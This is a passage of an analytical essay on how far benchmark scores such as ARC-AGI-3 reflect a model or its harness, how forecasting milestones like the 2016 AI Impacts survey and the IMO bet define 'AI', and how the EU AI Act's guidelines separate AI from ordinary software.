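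| none | 35.2% | 96.7% | 61.5 |

Astra scored 34 points higher at its lowest setting with the adapter than at its highest setting on the Standard harness. The adapter's best run was also cheaper, at $18,817 against $26,098. Oddly, on the Standard harness the model scored twice as high with no reasoning as with a little. ARC Prize scores a single run rather than an average of several, so small differences in the table may be luck.

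Much of the coverage compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%. In TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, the outlet points out that Sol's figure came from the Standard harness, and concedes that its own launch report made the same comparison. Two subtractions split the 92.1 points between the scores:

62.7 − 7.8 = 54.9 points between the two models on the Standard harness

99.9 − 62.7 = 37.2 points between the two harnesses with Astra

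Sol's 7.8% and Astra's 62.7% both come from maximum effort, so the 54.9-point gap between them is a fair measure of how much better Astra was with minimal help. The 37.2-point gap between the harnesses compares scores from two effort levels. At equal effort, that gap is 35.9 points at maximum and 45.1 at high.

The split also depends on which change comes first. The other order is to give Sol the adapter and then replace Sol with Astra. ARC Prize has not published Sol's score with the adapter on the hidden games, but retained reasoning and compaction raised its score on the public games by 25 points. If Sol gained as much on the hidden games, it would score 32.8% there, and switching to Astra would account for the other 67.1 points. On either calculation, the better model explains more of the rise than the better memory does, so TNW's headline is an overstatement.

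In November's results, which company had the better model at ARC-AGI-3 depended on the harness. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% with the adapter and 70.3% on the Standard harness, which provides minimal help, according to ARC Prize figures quoted in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (Mowshowitz, 2026). Claude Fable 5.2, Anthropic's strongest public model, scored almost nine points higher on the Standard harness, at 79%, according to *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (Mowshowitz, 2026). ARC Prize's results table lists Fable 5.2 at 97.72%, presumably with the adapter, which would put it slightly behind Astra.

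The November scores also give a practical reason to keep the harder test. With the adapter, Astra could improve by only a tenth of a point between September and November, because it had nearly reached the maximum. On the Standard harness, it gained 7.6 points and was still almost 30 points below the maximum.

### A common setup or the product as sold?

ARC Prize defends the Standard harness because a shared interface lets people compare models from different companies, and because it believes a future AGI should be able to solve the games under these conditions. Without a common setup, a company could raise its score by improving its scaffold, and outsiders would struggle to tell that from a better model. Retained reasoning makes the two even harder to tell apart, because ARC Prize passes it from one request to the next without being able to read it.

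OpenAI's argument is that nobody uses the model in the Standard condition. It trained Sol to keep its reasoning during a conversation, and ChatGPT and its coding product Codex both do so. For someone deciding what to buy, a test that removes this feature measures a product that isn't on sale. (Safety testers have their own reason to use strong scaffolds, which is to find out the worst that a model could do.)

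Testing every model with the same setup can also be unfair. Throwing away private reasoning after each move handicaps a model more if it was trained to rely on that reasoning. The Decoder describes a dispute over whether ARC Prize had tested Sol through an older kind of connection that lacked features Anthropic's models already had. If it did, the July scores were not quite comparable, even on the Standard harness.

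In its post on Astra, ARC Prize said it would report both results from then on, with the conditions clearly labelled. Its policy in force in November is more cautious, stating that it "may" report both. Tools, including code execution, remain off unless a test's published settings allow them. The policy also caps the cost of a run at $10,000, and both of Astra's headline runs cost far more.

Publishing both scores is right, because they are useful to different people. A researcher comparing models needs the Standard score, while a customer who will use Astra through OpenAI's service should look at the adapter's score. But the two scores only help readers who keep them separate, and ARC Prize's table of results lists Sol's 7.78% and GPT-6's 99.95% in the same column, which encourages readers to make the comparison that TNW regretted.

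Neither score covers scaffolds from other companies. Strands Agents, an open-source toolkit for building agents, advertises 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3 for Claude Opus 5 with its scaffold, compared with 30.16% in ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026). Differences that large are a reason not to treat a low score on a minimal harness as proof that a model lacks the ability. But the scaffold may not explain the whole gap, since ARC Prize warned in 2025 that scores from outsiders often differ in their prompts and choice of tasks.

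### Can tools hide a missing ability?

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks et al., 2025) makes a careful case for assessing a model apart from its tools. It defines AGI as an AI that matches or exceeds the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. The paper divides this standard into ten broad abilities based on an established theory of human intelligence, including knowledge, reasoning, working memory and long-term memory. Each counts for 10% of the total score. GPT-5 scored just under 60%, with nothing for storing new long-term memories, because the model does not change when a conversation ends.

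Hendrycks and colleagues argue that products hide this gap through "capability contortions", which use a strength in one area to make up for a weakness in another. For example, a model that can't form lasting memories can reread a very long transcript before each reply, and one that recalls facts unreliably can search the web. The product then looks more generally capable than the model is, and may fail when the workaround fails.

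Compaction, for example, lets Astra carry what it has learned from one level of a game to the next in a summary. The 99.9% score is not evidence that Astra would remember the game a week later without the transcript, though a person who had played it might well remember it. A company that wants an assistant to learn a job over several years would be wrong to infer from ARC-AGI-3 that Astra can do so.

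The obvious reply is that people use tools too. Few accountants could do their work without a spreadsheet, and nobody concludes that they lack the ability. The philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers extended this argument in 1998 with the example of Otto, a man with Alzheimer's disease who keeps addresses in a notebook. They argued that the notebook does for Otto what memory does for other people and should count as part of his mind. Otto's constant access to the notebook and automatic trust in it mattered to their argument. Compaction meets those conditions fairly well for someone using Astra through OpenAI's products, but a solver that researchers attach for one benchmark does not.

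I don't expect this reply to persuade Hendrycks and colleagues, and they don't have to accept it. It is convincing about whether a job gets done, but their definition is meant to identify which abilities a system has by itself. Similarly, an examiner who wants to know whether a child can multiply will take the calculator away, even though the child will own one later.

Comparing a model with people requires giving both the same tools. ARC Prize also tested Astra in a scaffold called PRO-LONG, where it could run its own code. In a maze game with guards, Astra wrote one program to find routes, another to handle combat and a third to predict the patrols. The human testers could not run code and had no scratch pad, so ARC Prize describes these results as the combined performance of the model and its tools. That seems right for comparing Astra with people. But Astra wrote the programs itself,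 and a person who wrote three such programs during a game would get full credit for them.

### Four runs that would assign the credit

An experiment can settle much of this question. It needs four runs on the same unseen tasks, with the same limits on attempts and actions: the model with a minimal interface, the full scaffold with a weaker model, the scaffold with no model, and the scaffold with the model. In the run with no model, a random choice or a simple rule replaces the model wherever the scaffold would have called it. The scores below are invented.

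| Model alone | Scaffold, weaker model | Scaffold, no model | Both together | Where most of the credit belongs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 85% | 40% | 5% | 90% | the model |
| 10% | 85% | 5% | 90% | the scaffold, which needs a model but not a strong one |
| 10% | 85% | 85% | 90% | classical software in the scaffold |
| 10% | 15% | 5% | 90% | the combination |

In the last row, the model and the scaffold each achieve almost nothing alone, so there is no sensible way to divide the 90% between them. The accurate claim is that this model can do the task with this scaffold.

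Trinh and colleagues ran most of this experiment on AlphaGeometry. Its symbolic engine did hardly better with GPT-4 proposing points than with no model, but far better with the trained model, which clearly deserves credit for the difference. In the ARC-AGI-3 preview, random play completed one more level than the language model. This was enough to show that completing five levels was no achievement, although random play was not the same scaffold with the model removed.

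For Astra and the adapter, the evidence suggests that the score belongs mainly to the model. The adapter cannot choose actions, so without a model it could only play at random, which scores very badly on efficiency. Sol, a weaker model, scored 38.3% on the public games with the same kind of memory. Astra scored 62.7% on the hidden games with minimal help. A fair claim is that Astra can learn these games about as efficiently as people do when it can keep its reasoning, and rather less well when it has to rely on short notes.

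An experiment by Agno, which makes software for building agents, looks more like the second row of the table. Agno had GPT-5.6 play ARC-AGI-3 games and write down what it learned, then gave the notes to a smaller model, Gemini Flash, whose score rose from 37.33 to 96.42. Because GPT-5.6 had done the learning, the higher score isn't evidence that Gemini Flash can learn an unfamiliar game, though it is a good result for anyone who wants the games played cheaply.

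Schema's case remains open because two of the four runs are missing. Zeng and colleagues give scores for Sol with and without Schema, and for Schema with other strong models. Running Schema with a small model, such as the version of Qwen that Tufa Labs used, would show how much the method depends on a very good one. For the run with no model, someone could replace the part of Schema that writes the rules with Rudakov and colleagues' graph search and allow the same number of actions. If either version scored close to 95% on games nobody had seen, Sol would deserve much less of the credit.

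## How should a forecasting question define "AI"?

A forecasting question needs resolution criteria, the written conditions that decide whether an event has happened. The question writer must specify, before there are any results, which solvers, scaffolds and human help a system may use. A 2016 survey left some of this open, and its graders later disagreed about whether AI had learned to sort a list of numbers.

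### Thirty-two tasks

In spring 2016, Grace (2016), of the forecasting project AI Impacts, asked readers to suggest concrete tasks that "AI can't do yet". Her team then surveyed researchers who had published at two leading machine learning conferences, and 352 answered. AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016) gives the wording of the 32 tasks. Each respondent saw four of them, chosen at random. Some respondents gave the number of years until a task had a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of being feasible, and others gave probabilities for fixed dates. A task counted as feasible if a leading lab with ample resources could get it working within a year, even if it chose not to.

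One of the tasks was to sort long lists of numbers. Every widely used programming language can already do this, so the task belongs on a list of things AI couldn't do only if "AI" means a system that learns, as under the method rule. Other tasks on the list fit other rules.

| Task | What the wording says about method | Closest rule |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Win at poker | nothing | result rule |
| Sort long lists | the system must learn to do it | method rule |
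| Beat professional testers at all Atari games | no game-specific knowledge | generality rule |
| Beat the best Go players | training on no more games than they have played | Chollet's limit on experience |

The Go task was demanding. AI Impacts estimated that AlphaGo had played about a hundred million games against itself, while the champion Lee Sedol had played about 50,000 in his life. None of the 32 tasks required an improvement on existing software.

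The survey also shows how much wording can affect a forecast. One group estimated when "unaided machines" would do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and its median answer for a 50% chance was 40 years. Another group answered a question about every occupation instead, and its median was 90 years. Machines that can do every task can presumably do every job, so the second estimate should not have been later than the first.

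### What the sorting milestones required

To meet the sorting milestone, a system had to learn to "efficiently sort" lists far longer than any it had trained on. AI Impacts wanted it to do this "the way Neural GPUs can do for addition", but "without being given the form of the solution". A Neural GPU is a neural network from 2015 that learned to add short numbers and could then add much longer ones. To explain the last condition, AI Impacts gave the counterexample of a network that had already learned to sort, but from training data that recorded each step a sorting program takes, which gave away much of the method.

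A second milestone was to "Write concise, efficient, human-readable Python code to implement simple algorithms like quicksort". The system had to write a program, not just sort lists itself. AI Impacts added that the system should be "given only" a specification of what counts as a sorted list and several examples of lists being sorted by quicksort.

Quicksort picks one number, moves the smaller numbers to its left and the larger ones to its right, and then does the same on each side. Starting from 4, 7, 1, 5, 2, it might pick 4 and produce 1, 2, 4, 7, 5. It would then pick 7 on the right and produce 1, 2, 4, 5, 7. To meet the milestone as AI Impacts seems to have meant it, a system would have to work out the procedure from a few sequences like this one.

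### Did anything learn to sort?

Levermore (2023) graded all 32 milestones in February 2023 and counted ten as met, including both of these. Zach Stein-Perlman of AI Impacts objected that language models should not count for either, because the wording required a particular kind of learning.

The quicksort dispute was about Codex, an OpenAI model that writes code. Codex had trained on public code, which includes many copies of quicksort, so it had seen far more than a specification and a few examples. Levermore replied that "given" refers to what a system receives in use, and that a limit on training would have been worded "trained only on". He cited the StarCraft milestone as a comparison, in which a system plays "given a video of the screen" but may presumably train on other material.

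Levermore's reading is consistent with the word "given", but it makes the condition pointless. A StarCraft program that receives only the screen image has a harder task however it was trained, because it can't read the enemy's position from the game's memory. Restricting what Codex receives doesn't make its task harder in the same way, because a model that has memorised quicksort can ignore the examples. Stein-Perlman's reading fits the purpose of the milestone better, though AI Impacts could have prevented the dispute by adding a few words about training data.

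For the sorting milestone, Levermore relied on Learned Sort, a program from 2020 that isn't a language model. It uses a learned model to estimate what share of a list lies below a given number. If the model estimates that 30% of a list of 1,000 numbers are below 17, the program puts 17 near position 300. An ordinary sorting method then corrects the small mistakes. In tests on lists of up to a billion numbers, it averaged 3.38 times the speed of C++'s standard sorting function.

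Stein-Perlman deferred to Levermore on this milestone, but Learned Sort is a doubtful case. The model learned how the numbers were distributed, but people wrote the procedure that sorts them, so the program seems to have had "the form of the solution" from the start. Learned Sort fits the added-value rule much better, because it beat good existing software.

These rulings also affect how accurate a later group of experts looks. AI Impacts repeated the survey in 2022 with the same wording, and the new respondents expected the quicksort milestone in 2025 and the poker milestone in 2027. Alexander, in *Through a Glass Darkly*, dates the two achievements to 2021 and 2019, and concludes that the experts had failed to predict things that had already happened. But if Codex doesn't count, the quicksort milestone was still unmet in 2022, and 2025 was a reasonable answer. Other forecasts in the survey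 still look wrong. ChatGPT appeared three months after it closed and, according to the judges Alexander cites, met five milestones that the experts had expected to take between four and ten years.

### Poker without a neural network

The poker milestone was to "Play poker well enough to win the World Series of Poker". All three judges counted it as met by Pluribus, a program that Brown and Sandholm (2019) built to play six-player Texas hold'em. In the test that Discover's *An AI Bot Just Beat Poker Pros In Six-Player Texas Hold’em* describes, Pluribus played 10,000 hands against five professionals over 12 days. It won an average of 0.048 big blinds a hand, or about 480 in total. (The big blind is the larger of the two forced bets that start a hand.)

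Pluribus learned by playing against copies of itself, but it did not use a neural network. After a practice hand, the program calculated how much better or worse each alternative to one player's decisions would have done. It added the differences to running totals, which Brown and Sandholm call regrets, and then chose actions with high regret more often.

In rock-paper-scissors, for example, suppose the program plays rock against paper and loses one point. Paper would have tied, one point better, and scissors would have won, two points better. In the simplest version of the method, the program would next play scissors two-thirds of the time and paper one-third. If its opponent learns the same way, their average strategies approach an equal mix of all three moves.

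Full poker has too many situations for this, so Brown and Sandholm simplified the game. Pluribus considered between one and 14 bet sizes at each decision, and when planning ahead it treated similar hands, such as a nine-high and a ten-high straight, as the same. Computing the basic strategy took eight days on one 64-core server and cost about $144 at cloud prices. During a match, Pluribus improved on that strategy by searching ahead, allowing for opponents who might switch to any of four ways of playing the rest of the hand, such as folding or raising more often.

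Under the result rule, it doesn't matter how Pluribus was built. Under the method rule, the answer depends on what counts as a learned model. Pluribus improved through experience, without a hand-written strategy or human games to copy, but people chose its bet sizes, groups of hands and search method. A question about "a system that learns" would probably include Pluribus, but one about "a neural network" would exclude it.

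The milestone is also vague about how strong a player has to be. The main event of the World Series of Poker is a long tournament with a lot of luck, so an excellent player will usually lose it and a good one can win. Ten thousand hands against professionals are better evidence of skill than one tournament victory, but they don't define "well enough to win".

### How much can one ruling change a score?

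Levermore measured the experts' accuracy with the Brier score, the average squared difference between each forecast and what happened:

Brier score = (1/n) × sum of (p − o)²

Here n is the number of forecasts, p is the probability, and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Perfect forecasts score 0, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25.

Levermore used the median expert's forecast for 5.5 years after the survey, to allow for the year a lab would need to implement a task. He rounded each probability down to 10%, 50% or 90%, and raised anything below 10% to 10%. The experts had given quicksort a 10% chance within three years and a 50% chance within ten, so its forecast became 10%. Because Levermore counted the milestone as met, it contributed a squared error of (0.1 − 1)² = 0.81.

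Across all 32 milestones, there are six terms of 0.81, seven of 0.25 and nineteen of 0.01:

(6 × 0.81 + 7 × 0.25 + 19 × 0.01) ÷ 32 = 6.80 ÷ 32 = 0.2125

Changing one ruling at a time gives these scores.

| Change to Levermore's grading | Forecast used | Old term | New term | Brier score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | – | – | – | 0.2125 |
| Sorting not met | 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.2125 |
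| Quicksort not met | 10% | 0.81 | 0.01 | 0.1875 |
| Poker not met | 90% | 0.01 | 0.81 | 0.2375 |

A stricter ruling on quicksort improves the experts' score, because they had doubted that the milestone would be reached so soon. Excluding Pluribus worsens their score, leaving them barely ahead of someone who always says 50%. The sorting ruling is perhaps the hardest of the three to get right, but it doesn't affect their score because they forecast 50%, which is equally far from both outcomes.

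The rounding exaggerates these effects. Linear interpolation between the three-year and ten-year quicksort forecasts gives a chance of about 24% at 5.5 years. With that figure, ruling the milestone unmet would improve the experts' score by 0.016 instead of 0.025.

Levermore's main conclusion doesn't depend on the quicksort ruling. The experts would have scored 0.24 if every date had been 1.2 times sooner and 0.25 if every date had been 1.2 times later. The quicksort forecast rounds to 10% in both cases, so a stricter ruling would lower all three scores by the same amount, and the actual forecasts would still score best.

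### Newman's criteria and a book from 1984

Better wording can prevent some of these disputes, but a clear milestone can still be not worth forecasting. In Second Thoughts' *Toward Better AI Milestones*, the software engineer Steve Newman suggests four criteria. A milestone should be clear and easy to evaluate, and reaching it should indicate a real effect on the economy and society. It should measure what people care about, not an easier substitute such as the bar exam for legal practice. Finally, it should rule out degenerate solutions, which satisfy the words but miss the point.

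Newman's example of a degenerate solution is Racter, a simple program credited with *The Policeman's Beard Is Half Constructed*, a 120-page collection of stories, poems and aphorisms published in 1984. He doubts a publisher would have taken the book if a person had written it. Yet it would have resolved a question about when a computer would first publish a work of fiction.

Newman's rules for a milestone about new theorems, scientific discoveries or engineering designs are meant to prevent this. He excludes results that look like flukes and results that people find publishable only because an AI produced them. Under the generality rule, he also excludes special-purpose systems such as AlphaFold, because he wants evidence of progress towards AGI. Someone interested in the effect of AI on biology should leave that rule out.

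The sorting milestone does poorly on these criteria because a network that learned to sort would have no obvious economic value. But Grace had asked for tasks from across the subfields of AI, including some that were nearly within reach, and sorting was a sensible test of whether networks could learn a general procedure. Newman's criteria are better suited to forecasting AI's effects on the world than to studying what networks can learn.

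Newman acknowledges that milestones about real work have their own problem. If a question asks what share of open requests on a software project AI can complete, the share could stay near zero however capable AI becomes, because as AI improves it will complete the easier requests and leave the harder ones open. He thinks only two of the milestones he considers meet every criterion: doing well in the Putnam mathematics competition and doing the laundry in a house the robot has never seen.

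### Would a 1996 proof have counted?

The theorem milestone was to "Routinely and autonomously prove mathematical theorems" good enough for top mathematics journals, "including generating the theorems to prove". The adverbs make it more demanding, but it doesn't mention learning, so a classical prover could qualify.

EQP's 1996 proof of the Robbins conjecture would not have met the milestone. The result could plausibly have appeared in a leading journal, but one proof doesn't show that a program can prove such theorems routinely, McCune adjusted the program's settings between runs, and Robbins had supplied the conjecture. If the milestone had only required a machine to prove a publishable theorem, classical software could have met it twenty years before the survey.

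In 2016 the median expert gave the milestone a 10% chance by 2026 and a 50% chance by 2066. The 2022 respondents put the 50% date at 2037. The proofs of autumn 2026 far exceed the standard of an ordinary journal article, but they don't fully match the milestone's wording. Alpöge guided Claude towards the Riemann hypothesis. Anthropic reported no human input in finding its core 3-SAT algorithm, but people had posed the problem.

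A very literal grader could therefore still rule the milestone unmet because the models didn't generate their own theorems. That seems too strict, since the survey question was only whether a leading lab could implement the task within a year. A lab whose model can prove the Riemann hypothesis could surely get it to propose and prove some publishable theorems. On that reading, AI met the milestone about forty years before the median date, in the year the experts had given a 10% chance.

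The experts were less pessimistic about most of the others. Fifteen of the 32 tasks had a median date of 2026, and Levermore counted six of those as met by early 2023.

### The olympiad bet

Some of the same problems arise in a bet between two AI-risk researchers, Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who disagreed in 2021 about how soon an AI could win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Christiano set out the terms in *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*. He gave an 8% chance that an AI built before the contest could win gold in any year from 2022 to 2025, and Yudkowsky gave at least 16%.

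Yudkowsky and Christiano were betting for credibility, not money. If an AI won gold, Yudkowsky would gain log₂(0.16 ÷ 0.08) = 1 bit of credit, because he had given that outcome twice the probability Christiano had. If none did, Christiano would gain only log₂(0.92 ÷ 0.84), or about 0.13 bits, because both had thought that outcome likely.

The time limits came from the IMO Grand Challenge, an earlier proposal for an AI contest. It also required developers to open-source their system before the olympiad began. Yudkowsky objected that this requirement could make a forecast fail even when the technical ability existed. Christiano's version required only that an AI built before the olympiad could win gold. He did not specify in his post whether the system had to learn, whether it could call a solver, or whether people could translate the problems for it.

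Readers quickly saw that a solver might win the bet. One pointed out that a program could prove the third problem from 2005 in a single line with a standard inequality technique. Another, who had served on the jury of a similar contest, thought the 2015 paper would have suited a set of specialised tools. Two of its problems were geometry that a program could solve by algebra, and three others were also fairly well suited to machines. Each problem is worth seven points, so such a program might have scored 35 out of 42 with little general ability in mathematics. Christiano largely agreed, and noted that four contests gave a program four chances at an easy set of problems.

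This matters because Christiano had said he expected a gold medal to raise his estimate of the chance of transformative AI by 2040 from about 25% to about 40%. A win by a polynomial solver and a few hand-written tools would have satisfied his terms but would hardly have justified such a large change.

The solver problem did not arise. OpenAI's experimental model reached gold level in July 2025. According to OpenAI's account, which Willison quotes in *OpenAI's gold medal performance on the International Math Olympiad*, the model worked from the official problem statements in two sessions of four and a half hours, with no internet or tools. Christiano accepted the outcome, and an online market on the question resolved to yes.

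Earlier remarks had caused some confusion by mentioning two deadlines. In *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*, Christiano distinguished an AI built before the 2025 contest from one built by the end of 2025. If a lab had first solved that year's problems in October, the winner would have depended on which deadline applied.

Christiano also learned less from the medal than he might have. Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* argued that five of the 2025 problems were easy or medium by olympiad standards, while the sixth was exceptionally hard and remained unsolved. Christiano had made a separate forecast, below 4%, about the hardest problem, and had said he would change his mind less if an AI won gold without being able to solve such problems. The two forecasts made the result easier to interpret, though the proofs of 2026 have since removed any doubt that AI can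 do hard mathematics.

### What Metaculus questions admit

A question on the forecasting website Metaculus about an AI winning an olympiad gold medal required the AI to be open source. *I bet $500 on AI winning the IMO gold medal by 2026* describes a private bet on similar conditions, except that it allowed closed systems. OpenAI's experimental model could therefore settle the private bet but not the Metaculus question. An open-source rule lets outsiders check a result, but it also turns a forecast about ability into one about what companies will publish. Having an independent group test a closed system would avoid most of this problem.

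Metaculus's most popular AI questions concern general AI and define it by combinations of tests. According to Alexander's 2023 description, the easier question requires an AI to pass the SAT (a university entrance exam), interpret ambiguous sentences and play video games. It must also explain its choices to judges and pass a Turing test, in which they try to tell it from a person. A developer could probably write a specialised program for some of these tasks, but it is much harder to make a bundle of separate programs explain all of them in conversation. Combining the tests is a practical way to apply the generality rule without examining how the system works.

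A combination of tests still needs rules about tools and human help. On the SAT's math questions, a system that calls an algebra program is tested on setting up the problem, while a system without one must also do the calculation. In a video game, a developer could write a scaffold that reads enemies' positions from the game's memory. A forecaster who expects strict rules should give a later date than one who expects loose rules, even if they agree about future models.

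The harder Metaculus question replaces some of these tests with expert-level questions, programming interviews and a Lego assembly task. A language model that had proved the Riemann hypothesis could still fail the Lego task because it had no robot hands. Requiring this task is reasonable if "general AI" should include physical work, but the question might resolve too late for someone concerned about AI doing scientific research.

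### The sorting milestone, rewritten

This version of the 2016 sorting milestone would leave forecasters and graders much less to argue about: "By 31 December 2028, will a neural network learn to sort lists 100 times longer than any in its training data?" The numbers below are suggestions that a question writer could change without changing the structure.

| Condition | Rule |
| --- | --- |
| Systems admitted | One neural network that starts with random weights and trains only on lists of up to 100 numbers, each paired with its sorted version. |
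| Tools | None. The surrounding program may feed in the list, store the network's working notes and run the network again, but it may not compare or move numbers itself. |
| Human help | People may design the network but may not show it the steps of a sorting method. The same design, retrained on short additions, must also learn to add numbers 100 times longer. |
| Budget | Final training costs at most $10,000 at public cloud prices. Going from 1,000 numbers to 10,000 may increase the computation per list by at most 20 times. |
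| Checking | After the developers submit the final weights, an independent group generates 1,000 lists of 10,000 numbers. The network gets one attempt at each and must sort at least 990 without a mistake. The weights may stay private. |
| Best existing software | Python's built-in sort takes the same test on an ordinary computer. The result reports its accuracy and speed beside the network's, but the network does not have to beat it. |

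The limit of 20 gives "efficiently" a definite meaning. A good sorting method does work roughly proportional to n × log n when sorting n numbers, so sorting 10,000 numbers takes about 13 times as much work as sorting 1,000. A method that compares every pair of numbers would need about 100 times as much, which exceeds the limit.

The question includes the addition test because it is hard to tell from a design alone whether a network learned to sort "without being given the form of the solution". Developers could build the steps of quicksort into a network and still say that it learned to sort. Building in a sorting method helps much less if the same design must also learn addition.

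Under these rules, Python's built-in sort doesn't qualify because nobody trained it. Learned Sort fails because ordinary code moves the numbers, and Codex fails because it trained on public code. All three could count under a different question. For example, someone asking whether AI can improve sorting software should allow any kind of system and require it to beat the best existing program on the same computer.

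The rules also exclude a language model that can sort 10,000 numbers by reasoning alone, because its training data would almost certainly include explanations of sorting. A forecaster interested in that ability could allow pre-trained models and drop the rules on training data, training cost and human help, while keeping the test and the ban on tools. The question would then be whether a model can carry out a long procedure accurately, rather than discover one.

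## Where do laws draw the line between AI and ordinary software?

Legislators need a single definition of AI that works for thousands of products, whereas forecasters can choose a different one for each question. In the European Union, a company whose product meets the legal definition can be fined up to 7% of worldwide annual turnover for prohibited uses of AI and up to 3% for breaking the rules on high-risk systems, according to the legal blog Data Protection Report. The official definitions in Europe and the United States leave it unclear whether much classical software counts as AI, and they treat hand-written rules and simple statistics differently.

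### The word "infers"

The EU's AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, applies mainly to "AI systems". Article 3(1) defines an AI system as a machine-based system that operates with some autonomy, may adapt after release, and "infers" from its input how to produce outputs that can influence a physical or virtual environment, such as forecasts, text, recommendations or decisions.

Most of these conditions exclude very little software. Under the European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025), a system has enough autonomy if it produces an output that no person controlled by hand or specified exactly, which is true of nearly every program. Adapting after release is optional, since the definition includes only that a system "may" do so. The requirement that a system "infers" is therefore the main condition separating AI from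 other software.

The Commission interprets "infers how to" more broadly than the everyday sense of working out a conclusion from facts, so that it also covers the stage at which people build the system. Recital 12, an explanatory passage in the Act's preamble, names two kinds of technique that make inference possible at that stage: machine learning and "logic- and knowledge-based approaches", in which a system draws conclusions from knowledge that people have encoded.

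But the same recital excludes systems that rely on "rules defined solely by natural persons to automatically execute operations". Experts who encode their knowledge in a program are usually writing rules, so the recital seems to both include and exclude their program. Data Protection Report describes this as a contradiction in the Act that the guidelines repeat and worsen.

### What the Commission put in and left out

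The Commission first published its guidelines in February 2025 and adopted the final text on 29 July. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can give an authoritative interpretation of the Act.

In paragraph 39, the Commission counts expert systems, deductive engines, and "search and optimisation methods" as logic- and knowledge-based AI. It even lists sorting among the operations by which such systems can "reason". EQP, the SAT solvers and Fast Downward would all count as AI systems if this paragraph were read alone.

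The Commission then describes systems that can infer "in a narrow manner" but may still fall outside the definition because they have little capacity to analyse patterns and adjust their own output. Paragraphs 42 to 45 cover learned models that speed up or approximate established methods, such as one that approximates cloud physics in a weather simulation and another that predicts network traffic so that a satellite can allocate bandwidth. The Commission reasons that these models improve a system's computing performance but don't adjust its decision-making "in an intelligent way". Many of the neural networks that McGreivy and Hakim reviewed would probably fall outside the Act on this basis, although they are learned models by any technical description.

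Paragraph 48 excludes classical heuristics, which the Commission describes as experience-based methods for finding approximate solutions efficiently. Its example is a chess program that uses minimax and a heuristic evaluation function, without having learned from data.

Paragraph 49 excludes any system whose performance "can be achieved via a basic statistical learning rule", even if the system technically uses machine learning. The Commission's examples include predicting tomorrow's temperature from last week's average. This resembles the added-value rule with a very low baseline, and it has the same odd consequence that a system's status depends on what other software can do. Suppose a shop trains a neural network to forecast its daily sales, but the network does no better than the average of past sales. Under a literal reading of paragraph 49, the network is not an AI system. If the shop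 then trains it on more data and it beats the average, it becomes one, although the technique is the same.

### A chess engine, an expert system, a route planner and a credit score

Deep Blue is close to the Commission's example of software that is not an AI system. But it also fits the general list of AI techniques in paragraph 39 very well, because it was a search program full of knowledge that experts had encoded. A specific example normally outweighs a general list, so Deep Blue is probably not an AI system under the guidelines.

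Modern Stockfish is harder to classify, because it evaluates positions with a neural network produced by machine learning. But paragraph 42 excludes models that speed up optimisation with "learned approximations, heuristics, or search strategies". Stockfish's makers could argue that this exclusion applies, since the network is a learned heuristic inside a classical search. The better answer is that the program counts as AI, because the network improves the moves Stockfish chooses rather than only saving time.

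The Commission classifies some medical expert systems as AI and others as non-AI. In paragraph 39 it calls early ones, which drew conclusions from a patient's symptoms, a "prominent example" of AI. In paragraph 55 it contrasts AI with "certain non-AI medical device expert systems" that rely on predefined rules. The Commission doesn't explain how to tell the two kinds apart.

The law could distinguish a program that follows a fixed list of steps from one that works out which rules to apply. If a doctor writes "fever and a stiff neck suggest meningitis" and "suspected meningitis needs urgent tests", a deductive engine can combine the two and recommend urgent tests for a patient with fever and a stiff neck, a conclusion that neither rule contains. This distinction would be a sensible way to reconcile the two halves of the recital, but it would also count the chess program as AI, because nobody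 writes down the moves that minimax will choose.

The guidelines don't settle whether a basic route planner that uses A* is AI. A* ranks routes by adding the distance already covered to the straight-line distance remaining. If the route over a bridge has covered 4 km with 5 km left, and the route through a tunnel has covered 3 km with 8 km left, it explores the bridge first, because 9 is less than 11. Paragraph 39 includes search methods, but paragraph 48 excludes heuristics, and the straight-line estimate is a heuristic. However, paragraph 48 concerns approximate solutions, and A* finds the shortest route exactly, since a straight line never overestimates the distance left to drive. The case for counting a planner as AI is stronger if it also predicts traffic from past journeys, unless a simple average would predict the traffic just as well.

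The credit score matters most, because lenders use such scores to decide who gets a loan. Logistic regression turns facts about an applicant into a probability. In this invented example, a bank predicts whether a borrower will default from the number m of payments the borrower has missed:

probability of default = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(3 − 0.8m))

Suppose a bank calculates a borrower's log-odds of default as 0.8 times the number of missed payments, minus 3. Someone with no missed payments then has a 5% chance of default, and someone with three has a 35% chance. If a computer found the numbers 3 and 0.8 by fitting them to old loans, the bank has used machine learning. But paragraph 42 of the European Commission's guidelines on the AI Act's definition of an AI system mentions "linear or logistic regression methods" as outside that definition. Data Protection Report read this as a possible exemption for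 much credit scoring and insurance underwriting, and thought it could be "hugely impactful".

The Irish Council for Civil Liberties rejects that reading in *AI system definition guidelines fail to provide clarity* (2025). It argues that the exclusion covers regression only where it helps to optimise something else. A regression used to decide who is eligible for a benefit is part of the decision-making, which paragraph 45 leaves within the Act. This interpretation is more convincing because the whole passage is about speeding up existing methods. Paragraph 49 doesn't clearly help the bank either, because a useful credit score has to predict risk better than assigning every applicant the average.

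### The criticism and the Commission's reasons

The Irish Council's second objection is that the Commission's position in paragraph 42 contradicts recital 12. Under the recital, a capacity to infer goes beyond basic data processing by enabling "learning, reasoning or modelling". The Commission accepts that the excluded models can infer but maintains that they do not go beyond basic data processing.

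The Council also calls some of the reasoning "bizarre". The Commission suggests that a system's long-established use may indicate that it does only basic data processing, and in paragraph 49 it excludes systems because of their performance. One possible defence of the first idea, offered by Data Protection Report, is that the Act addresses new technologies whose risks people don't yet understand. That is a fair reason to regulate new methods first, but a credit score that banks have used for decades can still treat some applicants unfairly.

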